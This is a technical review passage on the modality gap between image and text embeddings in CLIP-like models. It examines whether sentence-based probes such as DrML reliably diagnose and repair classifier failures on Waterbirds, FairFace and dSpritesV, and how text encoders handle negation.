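The theorem behind DrML also assumes that the average gap is at right angles to the directions in which images vary. Zhang and colleagues report an average cosine of 0.00 between the average gap and each image's deviation from the average image. That average would be near zero almost automatically, because the deviations sum to zero. The standard deviation of 0.06 is more informative. Random directions in 512 dimensions would give about 0.04, so the assumption holds fairly well.

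The assumption that image embeddings average to zero once the gap direction is removed holds less well. Zhang and colleagues found that the coordinates of this average vector have a mean of 0.00 and a standard deviation of 0.02. Across 512 coordinates, this gives the vector a length of about 0.45. A head trained without an offset or centring may therefore learn to use the gap direction.

### Where the gap comes from

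The explanations for the gap predict different residuals, which makes the dispute about its cause relevant to testers.

Liang and colleagues start from what they call the cone effect. A deep network with nonlinear layers maps even very different inputs to similar directions, so its outputs occupy a narrow cone. In a ResNet with random weights, the average cosine similarity between two photographs was 0.99, and random noise inputs also produced cones. Each of 25 random initializations of a network gave a different cone. The outputs of the image encoder and the text encoder therefore occupy different regions before training.

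A gap caused by initialization would be fairly harmless, since it would add the same offset to every pair. To find out how much initialization contributes, Liang and colleagues trained two CLIP models on MS-COCO. The first started with a gap of 1.19, which grew to 1.30. For the second, they rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings before training, which left a gap of 0.04 that then grew to 0.75. Initialization affects the size of the final gap, but training can produce more than half of it even when the starting gap is close to zero.

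The gap persists partly because of the temperature in the contrastive loss. Liang and colleagues moved the trained CLIP model's image and text embeddings towards each other. At CLIP's temperature of 1/100, the loss was lowest at the existing distance and rose as the gap closed. At higher temperatures, closing the gap lowered the loss, and fine-tuning CLIP at temperatures of 1/10 or 1 greatly reduced the gap or closed it. In a simulation with six image-caption pairs, a low temperature favoured keeping the gap only if two images each lay closer to the other's caption than to their own.

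Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, argue that the contrastive loss alone is enough to create the gap. They replaced CLIP's text encoder with a second image encoder and gave both encoders the same 2,048 photographs, so there were no captions and no mismatched pairs. They also aligned the two sets of embeddings before training. After 1,200 epochs, the loss had fallen from 4.83 to zero, and a linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two encoders' outputs apart had risen from chance to 100%.

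This shows that the loss can separate two sets of embeddings even when they carry identical information. The result explains much less about the size of CLIP's gap, because the two averages ended up only 0.06 apart. A constant offset that small changes the score from a unit-length weight vector by at most 0.06.

Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, attribute the gap mainly to an information imbalance, meaning that a photograph shows far more than its caption mentions. The image encoder's output can't depend on the caption, so if some people would write "a gull" and others "a gull in a forest", the best image embedding is a compromise that gives a lot of weight to things captions nearly always mention, usually objects, and less to the rest. Matching pairs then can't line up perfectly, and the model can only lower its loss further by pushing images away from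 the captions of other images. Schrodi and colleagues argue that this drives image and text embeddings apart.

They tested this on pictures of handwritten digits that varied in thickness, swelling, fractures, size and colour. The captions always named the digit and listed a varying number of the other attributes, while the pictures stayed the same. The gap was smaller when the captions listed more attributes. With complete captions, training closed the gap even when it was large at the start. They then trained three CLIP models on about 12 million web images, one with the full captions, one with half of each caption and one with a quarter. Again, fuller captions led to a smaller gap.

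These results fit with those of Fahim and colleagues better than the two papers' conclusions suggest. A gap of 0.06 is nearly closed on the measure that Schrodi and colleagues use, even if a flat boundary can still separate the image and text embeddings. It seems likely that missing information accounts for much of the gap's size, and that the loss can keep a small separation even when no information is missing.

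For text probes, information imbalance is the most worrying explanation, because it predicts residuals that depend on content. In another experiment, Schrodi and colleagues trained five models on the digits, each with a different attribute that the captions always mentioned. Each model's embeddings were biased towards that attribute. How often a word occurs overall seems to matter less than how likely a caption is to mention the thing it describes when it is visible in the picture. In LAION-2B, a collection of two billion captioned web images, words for attributes are more common than words for objects, yet most models are biased towards objects. Captions often leave out the background, which is what a tester of the Waterbirds head wants to vary.

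The error could go in either direction. Schrodi and colleagues found that the bias is stronger in image encoders than in text encoders, because a text encoder can encode all the words it receives. A sentence that names the forest may therefore overstate the background compared with a photograph. A head with a background weight of 0.8 instead of 1.5 scores the photograph of the waterbird in the forest at $0.5 - 0.8\times 0.5 = 0.1$ and classifies it correctly. If the sentence has −0.8 for the background rather than −0.5, the head scores it at $0.5 - 0.8\times 0.8 = -0.14$, and the tester reports a failure that doesn't exist. An ordinary caption that doesn't mention the forest would understate the background.

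The size of the gap may also vary with how predictable the caption is. Schrodi and colleagues took a model trained on full captions and fine-tuned it on quarter captions, which made captions harder to match to images. The gap grew considerably more when they fixed the temperature than when they let training adjust it. They infer that a larger gap can encode uncertainty, as the temperature does. The whole model shares one temperature, but training can adjust each embedding separately, so if they are right, images that people describe in many different ways could have larger gaps than others.

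### Collapsed dimensions and pairs that can't line up

Yi, Douady and Chen (2025), in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, prove that in their model, minimising the contrastive loss closes the gap even if the two kinds of embedding have to stay in separate cones. The gap remains only if each kind has collapsed into its own subspace. *Connect, Collapse, Corrupt* also starts from collapsed dimensions, but treats them as constants left over from initialisation.

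In the simplest case, image embeddings lie in one flat slice through the origin and text embeddings in another, tilted against the first. Let $c_x$ and $c_y$ be the directions of the average image and the average text. At the minimum of the loss, a matching pair has the same component $p_i$ in the subspace that the slices share. If the images are also arranged among themselves exactly as the texts are, it follows that

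$$x_i = p_i + s_i c_x,\qquad y_i = p_i + s_i c_y,\qquad s_i=\sqrt{1-\|p_i\|^2}$$

so the gap of each pair is $s_i(c_x-c_y)$. Its length varies, because $s_i$ does, but its direction is always the same. Yi, Douady and Chen show that such pairs are not perfectly aligned, meaning that a photograph can be more similar to another photograph's caption than to its own. A linear head has an easier task. If it ignores the direction $c_x-c_y$, it gives both members of the pair the same scores.

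The formula predicts a cosine of 1 between a single pair's gap and the average gap, but Zhang and colleagues measured 0.70 in real embeddings. About half of the squared length of CLIP's gaps therefore lies in directions the formula doesn't account for. Yi, Douady and Chen acknowledge that CLIP arranges images and texts differently, citing Schrodi and colleagues.

Schrodi and colleagues compared the order of each class's nearest neighbours among image embeddings with the order among text embeddings. They used a distance that is 0 for identical orders and about 0.5 for unrelated ones. CLIP scored 0.34 on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and about 0.50 on CIFAR-100 and three sets of 100 ImageNet classes. Taken literally, a score of 0.50 means the two orders are unrelated. This is hard to reconcile with how well the same kind of model transfers between text and images, so the exact figure should be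 treated with some caution.

Evidence that residuals are not just noise comes from comparing separately trained models. Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, took pairs of models from the CLIP, SigLIP and FLAVA families and looked for a rotation or reflection $Q$ that maps one model's centred image embeddings onto the other's. They found a good fit, and the same $Q$ also aligned the centred text embeddings, although they had fitted it on images alone. If $Q$ maps both members of a matching pair correctly, it must also map the difference between them:

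$$\tilde r = \tilde x-\tilde y\approx Qx-Qy = Qr$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the centred embeddings in the first model, and the tildes mark the second. The residual in one model is then approximately a rotated copy of the residual in the other. *Connect, Collapse, Corrupt* describes the residual as random noise left over when training stops, but such noise would be unlikely to recur in a model with different training data and a different architecture. The fit is only approximate, so part of the residual could still be random.

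### What happens when people remove the gap

Yi, Douady and Chen compared three ways of closing the gap in a finished CLIP model. Translation moves the images towards the texts by the average gap and rescales them to length one. Removal sets the few coordinates that differ most between images and texts to zero. Their own method projects both kinds of embedding onto an estimate of the subspace they share, which had 212 dimensions on MS-COCO. The table shows the angle between the average image and the average text on CIFAR-100, and the zero-shot accuracy on three datasets:

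| Treatment | Angle, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2° | 89.0% | 65.2% | 63.3% |
| Translation | 30.5° | 81.0% | 54.5% | 60.4% |
| Removal of a few coordinates | 73.2° | 14.9% | 6.4% | 49.5% |
| Projection onto shared subspace | 30.4° | 86.4% | 64.5% | 62.5% |

None of the three improved accuracy, and removal severely reduced it on the two CIFAR datasets. Removal was based on a finding by Schrodi and colleagues that two coordinates are enough to separate images from texts perfectly. These coordinates vary a lot within images and hardly at all within texts, or the other way round, so they are not constant offsets and also contribute to the residual. As Schrodi and colleagues removed more coordinates, the gap gradually closed, while performance dropped sharply and then partly recovered.

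The results for translation seem to contradict some recent work. Hong and colleagues got good classification results in *TextME* by treating centred embeddings as interchangeable, and Sharma and Saxena found that centring raised zero-shot accuracy. But Gupta and colleagues report that closing the gap by translation distorts the geometry and significantly lowers CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-100, in line with the table. They still centre embeddings when comparing models, so they don't object to all subtraction of averages.

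Some of this disagreement probably arises because centring and translation are different operations, even though both bring the averages together. A zero-shot classifier picks the class $c$ with the highest $x\cdot y_c$. Subtract a vector $v$ from every image and a vector $u$ from every text, and leave out any rescaling:

$$(x-v)\cdot(y_c-u) = x\cdot y_c - v\cdot y_c - (x-v)\cdot u$$

The last term is the same for every class, so it can't change the predicted class, but $v\cdot y_c$ can. Centring sets $v$ to the average image embedding $\bar x$, which subtracts each class's average similarity to all images. This removes the advantage of classes whose names resemble every photograph. Translation sets $v$ to $\bar x-\bar y$, which makes the same correction but also adds $\bar y\cdot y_c$, favouring classes whose text is close to the average text. Rescaling to length one changes the similarities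 further.

Neither result applies directly to text probes. A trained head doesn't compare images with texts. The tester adds the average gap to each sentence's embedding, leaves the image embeddings unchanged, and doesn't need to rescale anything. The loss of accuracy in the table is therefore not a reason to expect bad probes.

Good zero-shot accuracy after a correction doesn't guarantee that text embeddings will be good probes. Suppose an image embedding has a component orthogonal to every text embedding. Apart from its effect on rescaling to unit length, this component doesn't change any image-text similarity, so it doesn't affect contrastive training or zero-shot tests. A head trained on photographs can still give it a large weight, and text probes can't reproduce its effect because no text embedding contains it.

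Tests on trained heads are closer to what testers need. Centring clearly helped Zhang and colleagues' heads that were trained on photographs and then given sentences, but it had little benefit in the reverse direction. A linear head trained on MS-COCO captions had a macro F1 of 48.3 on photographs without centring and 47.7 with it. On ImageNet, centring raised a linear head's accuracy on photographs from 49.5% to 50.5% but lowered a small network's from 45.5% to 44.4%. Removing the average gap evidently doesn't make the two kinds of embedding interchangeable in general.

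### Adding noise

In the captioning experiment from *Connect, Collapse, Corrupt*, adding random noise during training helped far more than centring. Noise had a smaller advantage in text-to-image generation, where the model was trained on image embeddings alone. Its FID, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones (lower is better), was 29.8 with neither step, 21.7 with centring, 19.8 with noise and 19.6 with both.

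For a linear head with a squared-error loss, it is easy to work out what noise does. If $\epsilon$ has variance $\sigma^2$ in every coordinate and is independent of the image, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|W(x+\epsilon)-\tilde e_c\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|Wx-\tilde e_c\|^2 + \sigma^2\|W\|_F^2$$

The second term is the penalty on large weights from the theorem behind DrML, with $\lambda=\sigma^2$. Training with noise therefore shrinks the weights most in directions where photographs barely vary, including the direction of the gap. This makes a head less sensitive to random residuals, but it doesn't correct a residual that makes every forest look less like a forest.

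It also requires training a new head, which may have different flaws from the head the tester wanted to examine. Adding noise to the sentences instead doesn't change the classifier, but under a linear head, the average score of a noisy sentence is the same as its score without noise.

### Equal averages and unequal distributions

In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed attempt to separate the parts of the gap. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each embedding as a weighted sum of about 20 directions from a large dictionary. A small penalty during training encouraged the network to use the same directions for a photograph and its caption. They then sorted the directions, which they call concepts, by whether each is active for images, texts or both.

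Most concepts were active for both images and texts. A few very strong ones were active only for images or only for texts, and these behaved like constant offsets, roughly in line with the optimistic view. But some weaker image-only and text-only concepts, such as signs of bad cropping in images and patterns of names in text, varied from input to input.

Giving images and captions the same average did not make their distributions equal. Dhimoïla and colleagues measured the distance from each image and each caption to its tenth-nearest image. After they shifted the averages together, these distances were still clearly larger for captions than for images. When they instead removed all one-sided concepts, the two sets of distances nearly coincided.

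In five of the six models tested, this hardly affected retrieval, lowering recall by at most about 0.02. But recall fell by 0.125 in the smaller CLIP model, the version for which Zhang and colleagues reported the gap on MS-COCO. The method also operates on the autoencoder's reconstructions rather than the original embeddings, and for the smaller CLIP model these capture only 84% of the variation.

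Removing image-only concepts from photograph embeddings also creates a problem for diagnosis, because it changes the input of the classifier under test. If the head relies on bad cropping, the cleaned-up embeddings would make it look better than it is. Removing text-only concepts from a sentence embedding is fine, because they can only distort the output of a head trained on photographs.

Another way to cancel the constant part of the gap is to start from the embedding of a real photograph and add the difference between two sentence embeddings, for example "a gull in a forest" minus "a gull on the ocean". Dhimoïla and colleagues found that these combinations tend to land outside the region of real image embeddings. Keeping only the shared concepts of the text difference lowered their score (lower is better) from 0.97 to 0.77 for the smaller CLIP model and from 0.99 to 0.61 for SigLIP2, a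 newer version of SigLIP.

### Training encoders with a smaller gap

Fine-tuning the encoders can also shrink the gap. Fahim and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on MS-COCO with extra loss terms that pull matching pairs together and spread the image embeddings and the text embeddings each more evenly. With 128-dimensional embeddings, the distance between the image and text averages fell from 0.66 with the ordinary loss to 0.08. A linear classifier could then tell image from text embeddings with 73% accuracy, down from 100%. Retrieval stayed about the same, and zero-shot accuracy improved slightly on most of the five datasets tested.

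The work of Schrodi and colleagues suggests fuller captions as another remedy that addresses the residual more directly. If captions mention backgrounds more consistently, training puts more pressure on the image encoder to represent them as strongly as the text encoder does. Neither approach helps someone who has to test an existing classifier, since a new encoder needs a new head.

That tester can at least estimate the error, $W\bar r_a$, from captioned photographs without class labels. The tester feeds the embeddings of each photograph and its caption to the head, corrects for the average gap, and averages the differences in score separately for each background. Photographs of the rare combination would be best, but the tester usually lacks them. Landbirds in forests and waterbirds on water could stand in for them if the error for a given background is the same whichever bird is in the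 photograph, but that assumption also needs testing.

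## Do text scores match errors on real images?

How much the residual matters depends on the head, so we can't judge how well text probes work by measuring the gap. A more direct test is to compare scores for the same slices from sentences and from real images. Zhang and colleagues did this for classifiers with three kinds of known flaw. The sentence scores identified the worst slices each time, and they were close to the true accuracy for contexts rare in the training data. But for colours the classifier had never seen, they predicted failures that didn't happen.

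### Three classifiers with known flaws

In each experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a head on CLIP embeddings of a skewed set of images and tested it on a more varied set.

On Waterbirds, the flaw is the spurious correlation between bird type and background. The test set has about 1,200 images, and the reported accuracies are consistent with 133 waterbirds and about 466 landbirds on each kind of background.

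FairFace is the example of a data shortage. The gender classifier's training set matches the racial makeup of Montana, with 92.8% White, 6.4% Indian, 0.5% Asian and 0.3% Black faces. Only about 50 of its 17,000 faces are Black. The 11,000 test faces were not resampled.

The third dataset, dSpritesV, represents contexts that are missing from the training data altogether. It has 10,000 computer-drawn triangles and squares in six colours, three sizes and four positions. The head trained on 1,300 images, all orange triangles or green squares, and then classified the shapes in the other 8,700.

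Zhang and colleagues compared the head's performance on sentences with its performance on images for every combination of the listed attributes. The table gives the number of combinations, not counting the 80 rewordings of each sentence, and two measures of agreement. The Pearson correlation measures how close the pairs of scores lie to a straight line. The Spearman correlation uses only the scores' ranks, so it measures whether the combinations fall in the same order for sentences and images. Both correlations equal 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relationship.

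| Dataset | Combinations | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 800 (200 species, 4 places) | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| FairFace | 126 (7 races, 9 ages, 2 genders) | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| dSpritesV | 36 (6 colours, 3 sizes, 2 shapes) | 0.70 | 0.79 |

If the scores follow bell curves, Spearman correlations like these mean that 70 to 75% of slice pairs are in the right order. The baseline, which tested the head on 20 generated images per slice, had lower correlations on all three datasets. The text correlations depend on wording, especially on FairFace, where a single bare list of attributes per slice gave a correlation of only 0.08.

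Zhang and colleagues then merged the combinations into larger slices and listed the most important ones:

| Slice | Text score | Accuracy on images |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 32.6% | 32.3% |
| Landbird on water | 70.3% | 65.2% |
| Waterbird on water | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| Landbird on land | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Black faces | 91.3% | 90.0% |
| Indian faces | 92.7% | 94.5% |
| Asian faces | 93.1% | 93.8% |
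| White faces | 94.3% | 96.0% |
| Green triangle | 16.4% | 6.2% |
| Orange square | 29.9% | 3.4% |
| Pink triangle | 50.4% | 98.6% |
| Red triangle | 56.5% | 99.5% |

### False alarms on unseen colours

The text score for waterbirds on land is very close to the measured accuracy, but partly by luck. With 133 images, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about four percentage points, so even a perfect prediction would usually be further off. The text scores also predict accuracy well for the other Waterbirds groups, and they rank all four groups correctly.

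Both severe failures on dSpritesV also showed up in the text scores. In the training images, colour and shape predict the class equally well, so a head can learn either. Green triangles put the two in conflict, and this head classified 94% of them as squares, so it must have relied mainly on colour.

The pink and red triangles are false alarms. The sentences suggest that the head is close to guessing on them, but it classified nearly all the images correctly. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless count pink triangles as a correctly identified error slice, because the training data contained no pink shapes. That is a reason to suspect a failure, but their own table shows that the head classified pink triangles accurately.

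Some of the mismatch may come from comparing different quantities. In the final version of the method, the text score is the average probability of the correct class, while the image score is the share of correct answers. If a head gave the correct class a probability of 0.6 for every pink triangle, its accuracy on them would be 100%. But a tester who has only the sentences can't tell whether an unsure head is right or wrong.

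Neither green triangles nor pink triangles appeared in the head's training data, which included other green objects and other triangles but nothing pink. In this small sample, text scores matched the results on real images for new combinations of familiar attributes, but not for new attributes.

This may happen because training adjusts a head's weights along the directions in which the training images differ. Whatever distinguishes pink from both orange and green probably lies partly outside those directions, where the weights stay close to their random starting values. Nothing in training then makes the head treat the word "pink" and the colour pink alike. A developer who still has the training images can check for this without collecting new ones, by training several heads from different starting weights. If the heads agree on the training images but give very different scores to sentences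 about pink triangles, those scores are weak evidence about any of the heads.

The influence scores raised the same false alarm about "pink", and a milder one about "red".

*Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2026) reports a loosely similar pattern in a test of whether CLIP's embeddings themselves respect a hierarchy of concepts. Violations among image embeddings tended to recur among text embeddings, but many text violations had no counterpart among the images.

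Text probes are most useful for contexts that nobody has photographed, but there is very little evidence on how well they work there. The Waterbirds and FairFace slices did appear in training, though rarely. For contexts absent from training, the published comparison covers four kinds of coloured shape, and the text scores were badly wrong for two of them.

### Worst slices, rankings and accuracies

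Text scores were best at identifying the slice with the lowest accuracy on images. Waterbirds on land and Black faces each had the lowest text score and the lowest image accuracy in their tables. On dSpritesV, the two real failures had the two lowest text scores, but the scores ranked them in reverse order.

This would already save a tester a lot of work, because the false alarms would only lead to collecting a few unnecessary images. A missed failure is more serious, and the dSpritesV results don't show how common those are, because the table lists only four of the 12 combinations of colour and shape. If the head had failed on blue squares but given sentences about them a high score, blue squares would not be in the table.

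The evidence is harder to interpret when text scores are used to rank all the slices. On Waterbirds, the 800 combinations contain about 1,200 test images, an average of 1.5 each. The measured accuracy of a single combination is therefore usually 0% or 100%. Even a perfect text score could not match such noisy measurements closely, so the comparison understates how well the text scores work.

But a text score can also do well here without knowing much. Suppose it reflected the accuracies of the four large groups perfectly and contained no information about individual species, or about oceans as opposed to lakes. Its Pearson correlation with the measured accuracy of slices with $n$ images each would be about

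$$\sqrt{\frac{V}{V+N/n}}$$

where $V$ is the variance in accuracy between the four groups, about 0.051, and $N$ is the average variance of a single right-or-wrong answer within a group, about 0.118. The result is 0.55 with one image per slice and 0.68 with two. The actual correlation of 0.68 is therefore good, but the text could have achieved it just by separating the four groups. It doesn't show that a tester can trust the order of two species on the same background.

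On FairFace, the Pearson correlation is higher than the Spearman correlation, probably because the text scores singled out a few unusually weak combinations but ranked the rest less accurately. Among the four racial groups, the scores ranked Indian and Asian faces in the wrong order, but accuracy on the two groups differs by less than one point.

Predicting accuracy is the least reliable use of text scores. The average error over the four listed slices was 2.0 percentage points on Waterbirds, 1.4 on FairFace and 32 on dSpritesV. The FairFace result is only slightly better than predicting the four groups' average accuracy for every group, which would have been off by 1.8 points because the groups had similar accuracies. The text-based predictions also understated the accuracy gap between Black and White faces, at 2.9 points instead of 6.0.

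A high correlation doesn't mean that text scores match accuracy on real images. Halving every text score or adding ten points to each leaves the Pearson correlation unchanged, and dSpritesV has both the highest correlations and the worst predictions. A tester with no images can't tell whether a score of 50% means an accuracy of 50%, as it might on Waterbirds, or 99%.

The influence scores can't fill this gap, because they measure how an attribute shifts predictions towards one class. Suppose old age makes the FairFace head less certain, so that the probability of "female" falls from 0.95 to 0.7 for women and rises from 0.05 to 0.3 for men. The average change is zero, although the head has become less reliable for both. The small age influences that Zhang and colleagues found are evidence against a spurious correlation between age and gender, but they don't show that the head works equally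 well at every age.

### Repairing the head with sentences

Zhang and colleagues also used the sentences to repair the classifiers, without any new images. They labelled each sentence about the error slices with its correct class and trained the existing head on those sentences for ten more passes.

They compared this with three alternatives. One was a new head trained on all the sentences from scratch. JTT ("just train twice") trains a model on images, then trains again with more weight on the images it got wrong. Group DRO, from the paper by Sagawa and colleagues that introduced Waterbirds, concentrates on whichever group currently has the highest loss, so it needs a background label for every training image. These are the accuracies on real Waterbirds images:

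| Slice | Original head | Further training on text | Text only, from scratch | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 32.3% | 55.6% | 56.4% | 58.7% | 73.7% |
| Landbird on water | 65.2% | 82.7% | 77.5% | 74.7% | 81.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 95.5% | 97.0% | 90.2% | 92.5% | 94.7% |
| Landbird on land | 99.8% | 98.9% | 94.4% | 97.6% | 94.4% |

Further training on text greatly improved performance on both weak slices with almost no loss elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this training outperforms JTT, which is true for landbirds on water but not for waterbirds on land. Group DRO did much better than either method for waterbirds on land.

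The successful repair does not prove that the diagnosis was right. The head trained from scratch on text classified 75 of the 133 images of waterbirds on land correctly, compared with 74 for the repaired head, although it had never been given the flawed training images and training it required no diagnosis. The improvement mainly shows that a classifier can learn something about photographs from sentences covering all combinations of bird and background.

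Park and colleagues later repeated the repair with a linear head on CLIP embeddings and got a very similar result. Worst-group accuracy rose from 33.5% to 54.8% with the DrML sentences. They also tried other bird and background words generated by a language model, and a filter that removed unsuitable words. The filter keeps a bird name only if CLIP's text encoder places it closest to the right class name and the head assigns it to the right class.

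| Words used for the repair | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (original head) | 33.5% | 96.1% |
| DrML's 204 words | 54.8% | 93.3% |
| DrML's words after filtering (181) | 59.5% | 94.2% |
| 800 generated words | 47.1% | 96.1% |
| Generated words after filtering (545) | 73.1% | 92.3% |

The weakness was the same in every row, yet worst-group accuracy after the repair ranged from 47% to 73%. The size of the improvement is therefore better evidence about the repair sentences than about the diagnosis. Park and colleagues also assume that the developer already knows the weakness, so they replicate only the repair.

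A successful repair rules out a false alarm. Training on sentences about pink triangles could not have improved accuracy much on a slice where it was already 98.6%. But the developer needs images of the slice to measure any improvement, and could have used the same images to test the diagnosis directly. A better control would be to train on sentences about slices the text had ranked as strong, and see whether the weak slices improve less than they did after the repair. Păduraru and colleagues made a similar comparison by penalising random concepts as well as the ones BEE had selected.

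The repair hardly worked on FairFace, raising accuracy on Black faces from 90.0% to 90.8%. Group DRO reached only 90.2%. The text scores correctly identified the weakest group, but they don't explain why it was weakest. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the lack of Black faces in the training set. That may be right, since even group DRO can learn little from 50 faces. But CLIP's image encoder could also represent gender less clearly in photographs of Black people, and then retraining the head would not help much. Training a head on a balanced sample of FairFace would distinguish the two explanations.

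Zhang and colleagues argue that text can also fix errors on unseen data, which JTT and group DRO cannot do. They report repair results only for Waterbirds and FairFace, so this claim remains untested on the dataset they designed for unseen data.

### Real images that could test the predictions

No one seems to have published a repeat of the slice comparison on natural photographs of animals or objects. FairFace is the only one of the three datasets with unedited photographs, and accuracy on it varied little between the listed groups. In the closest later test, which Méndez and colleagues ran on CelebA, the influence score usually failed to rank the responsible attribute first.

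Other later papers build on the method but do not repeat this comparison. *Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger* (2023) extends DrML to other vision models. *LADDER* (2024) also uses language to find error slices, but it combines the text with real validation images.

Suitable images do exist. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, introduced CounterAnimal, a set of 13,100 photographs of 45 kinds of animal from the nature website iNaturalist. They labelled the backgrounds by hand and measured how well a zero-shot CLIP classifier recognised each animal on each background. They kept the animals for which accuracy varied by more than five points. For each one, the background with the highest accuracy became the easy group and the one with the lowest became the hard group:

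| Animal | Easy background | Accuracy | Hard background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | Snow | 97.6% | Grass | 70.9% |
| Black swan | Water | 93.6% | Earth | 68.9% |
| Flamingo | Water | 79.7% | Sky | 55.5% |
| Vulture | Sky | 87.8% | Tree | 41.8% |
| Dung beetle | Earth | 56.9% | Hand | 17.0% |

The CLIP version that Zhang and colleagues used for DrML averages 69.1% accuracy on the easy photographs and 45.6% on the hard ones. Text probes can't predict these zero-shot results, because a zero-shot classifier would only compare the probe with other texts. A tester would have to train a head on the easy photographs and test it on the hard ones, a split that *SwordBench* (2026) already uses for another purpose. The tester could then write sentences for each animal on both backgrounds and compare 45 predicted drops in accuracy with 45 measured ones.

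Most of the hard photographs would probably be new combinations of familiar attributes, like the green triangles. For example, sky is the hard background for flamingos but the easy one for vultures, so the head would have seen sky in training, but not behind flamingos.

CounterAnimal is less suitable for counting false alarms because Wang and colleagues removed the animals for which the background made little difference. A method that always predicted trouble on the unusual background would nearly always be right, so text scores would have to predict which drops are large and which are small. The drops also partly reflect how the photographs were chosen. The CLIP model used for the selection loses 30.2 points, while another of the same design but with different training data loses 23.5. Networks trained on ImageNet also lose between 8 and 20 points, so some photographs in the hard group may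 simply be harder to classify.

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, doubt that backgrounds cause most of the errors on CounterAnimal. They hid groups of image patches from CLIP to see which regions its predictions depended on. By this measure, the background was responsible for only 6.2% of the errors on easy photographs and 7.3% on hard ones. About 60% of all errors were confusions between similar classes, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. The animals' poses also differ between the easy and hard photographs. For example, flamingos photographed against the sky may well be flying. The measure could miss some effects of the background, since a small influence might be enough to make CLIP confuse two similar animals. Even so, a text prediction about backgrounds could be correct and still fail to match the difference between the easy and hard photographs.

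Agarwal and colleagues built COVAR to separate these factors. They took 50 photographs of each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place the objects in 20 settings, from beaches to kitchens. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy was on average 23.8 points lower on these edited images than on the original photographs. The drop ranged from little or nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. Further edits change the viewpoint, size and orientation of the objects, bringing the total to 396,000 images.

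COVAR would be a much stronger test than Waterbirds. A head trained on ImageNet photographs could receive one sentence for each of the 660 combinations of object and setting. With 50 images per combination, the measured accuracies would have a standard error of at most seven percentage points. Classes whose accuracy barely changes between settings would also reveal false alarms in the text scores.

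The images are edited, and the editing itself could lower accuracy. In the supplement to *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal (2026) reports that people rated the edits 4.86 out of 5 on average for preserving the object, but this rating doesn't measure whether the scenes look natural. Comparing the 20 settings with each other, rather than with the original photographs, would remove most of this problem.

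*Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) reports that a CLIP model's zero-shot accuracy fell from 81.0% to 51.3% in a test on fruit in unusual colours. The model tends to confuse a yellow eggplant with other yellow things, such as lemons. Training a head on fruit in ordinary colours would show whether the false alarms about pink and red triangles also occur with more realistic objects.

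A tester with a large collection of labelled photographs could also search it for images that match a suspicious sentence. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) describes using CLIP to rank the images by their similarity to the sentence, then comparing the classifier's accuracy on the best matches with its accuracy on another sample. Small changes to the search appeared to alter the kind of images it returned. The search also favours images whose embeddings are closest to the sentence's, and a head is most likely to score those images as it scores the sentence. This could make text probes look more accurate than they are, unless people choose the matching images without CLIP.

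## Can the text encoder express what causes the errors?

A text probe can fail even if there is no modality gap, because the sentence's embedding may not describe the scene the tester had in mind. If the text encoder gives two sentences nearly the same embedding, every linear head gives them nearly the same scores, however differently it treats the two kinds of photograph. For two text embeddings $y$ and $y'$, the scores for class $c$ can differ by at most

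$$|w_c\cdot y-w_c\cdot y'|\le\|w_c\|\,\|y-y'\|$$

Mean centring can't help here because it shifts both embeddings by the same vector, leaving $y-y'$ unchanged. CLIP-like models have well-documented trouble with negation and with sentences that describe several objects. A tester can often avoid these problems by rewording the text, but some visual properties are hard to describe in any words.

### Negation

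Suppose a tester wants to know how a head treats landbirds away from water, and writes "a landbird, not on water". In the earlier three-coordinate example, the head gave the bird type a weight of 1 and the background a weight of 1.5. If "not" has no effect on the embedding, the sentence gets the score of a landbird on water. The same happens with waterbirds:

| Sentence | Score if "not" has no effect | Score of a forest photograph | Consequence |
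|---|---|---|---|
| A landbird, not on water | 0.25 (waterbird) | −1.25 (landbird) | False alarm |
| A waterbird, not on water | 1.25 (waterbird) | −0.25 (landbird) | Missed failure |

The tester would conclude that the head fails on landbirds on land and copes with waterbirds on land, which is the wrong way round.

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) measures how badly CLIP handles negation. Its benchmark, NegBench, includes multiple-choice questions in which a model has to pick the right description of an image from four. The correct answer may say what the image includes, what it doesn't include, or both. On VOC2007, a set of photographs labelled with 20 kinds of object, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct answer was affirmative and 3% of the time when it was negative. Guessing would give 25%. CLIP did worse than guessing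 because it often chose a sentence saying that something visible in the image was absent. A sentence about "no dog" still contains the word "dog", which matches a picture of a dog.

Alhamoud and colleagues also wrote 24 affirmative and 24 negated captions for each of several objects and plotted CLIP's embeddings of them in two dimensions. The two kinds overlapped, though they could still differ in ways a two-dimensional plot doesn't show. A text-only sentence encoder kept them apart. ConCLIP, a version of CLIP trained specifically on negation, separated negated captions from affirmative ones but gave nearly the same embedding to all the negated ones, whatever object they mentioned.

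Newer and larger encoders have not clearly solved this. In the same tests, SigLIP, the more recent AIMV2 and larger versions of CLIP did no better than CLIP. NegBench did not include SigLIP 2, so its results don't show whether that model does better. *NegVQA* (2025) found significant limitations in 20 vision-language models that answer questions about images. Performance first fell and then rose as model size increased.

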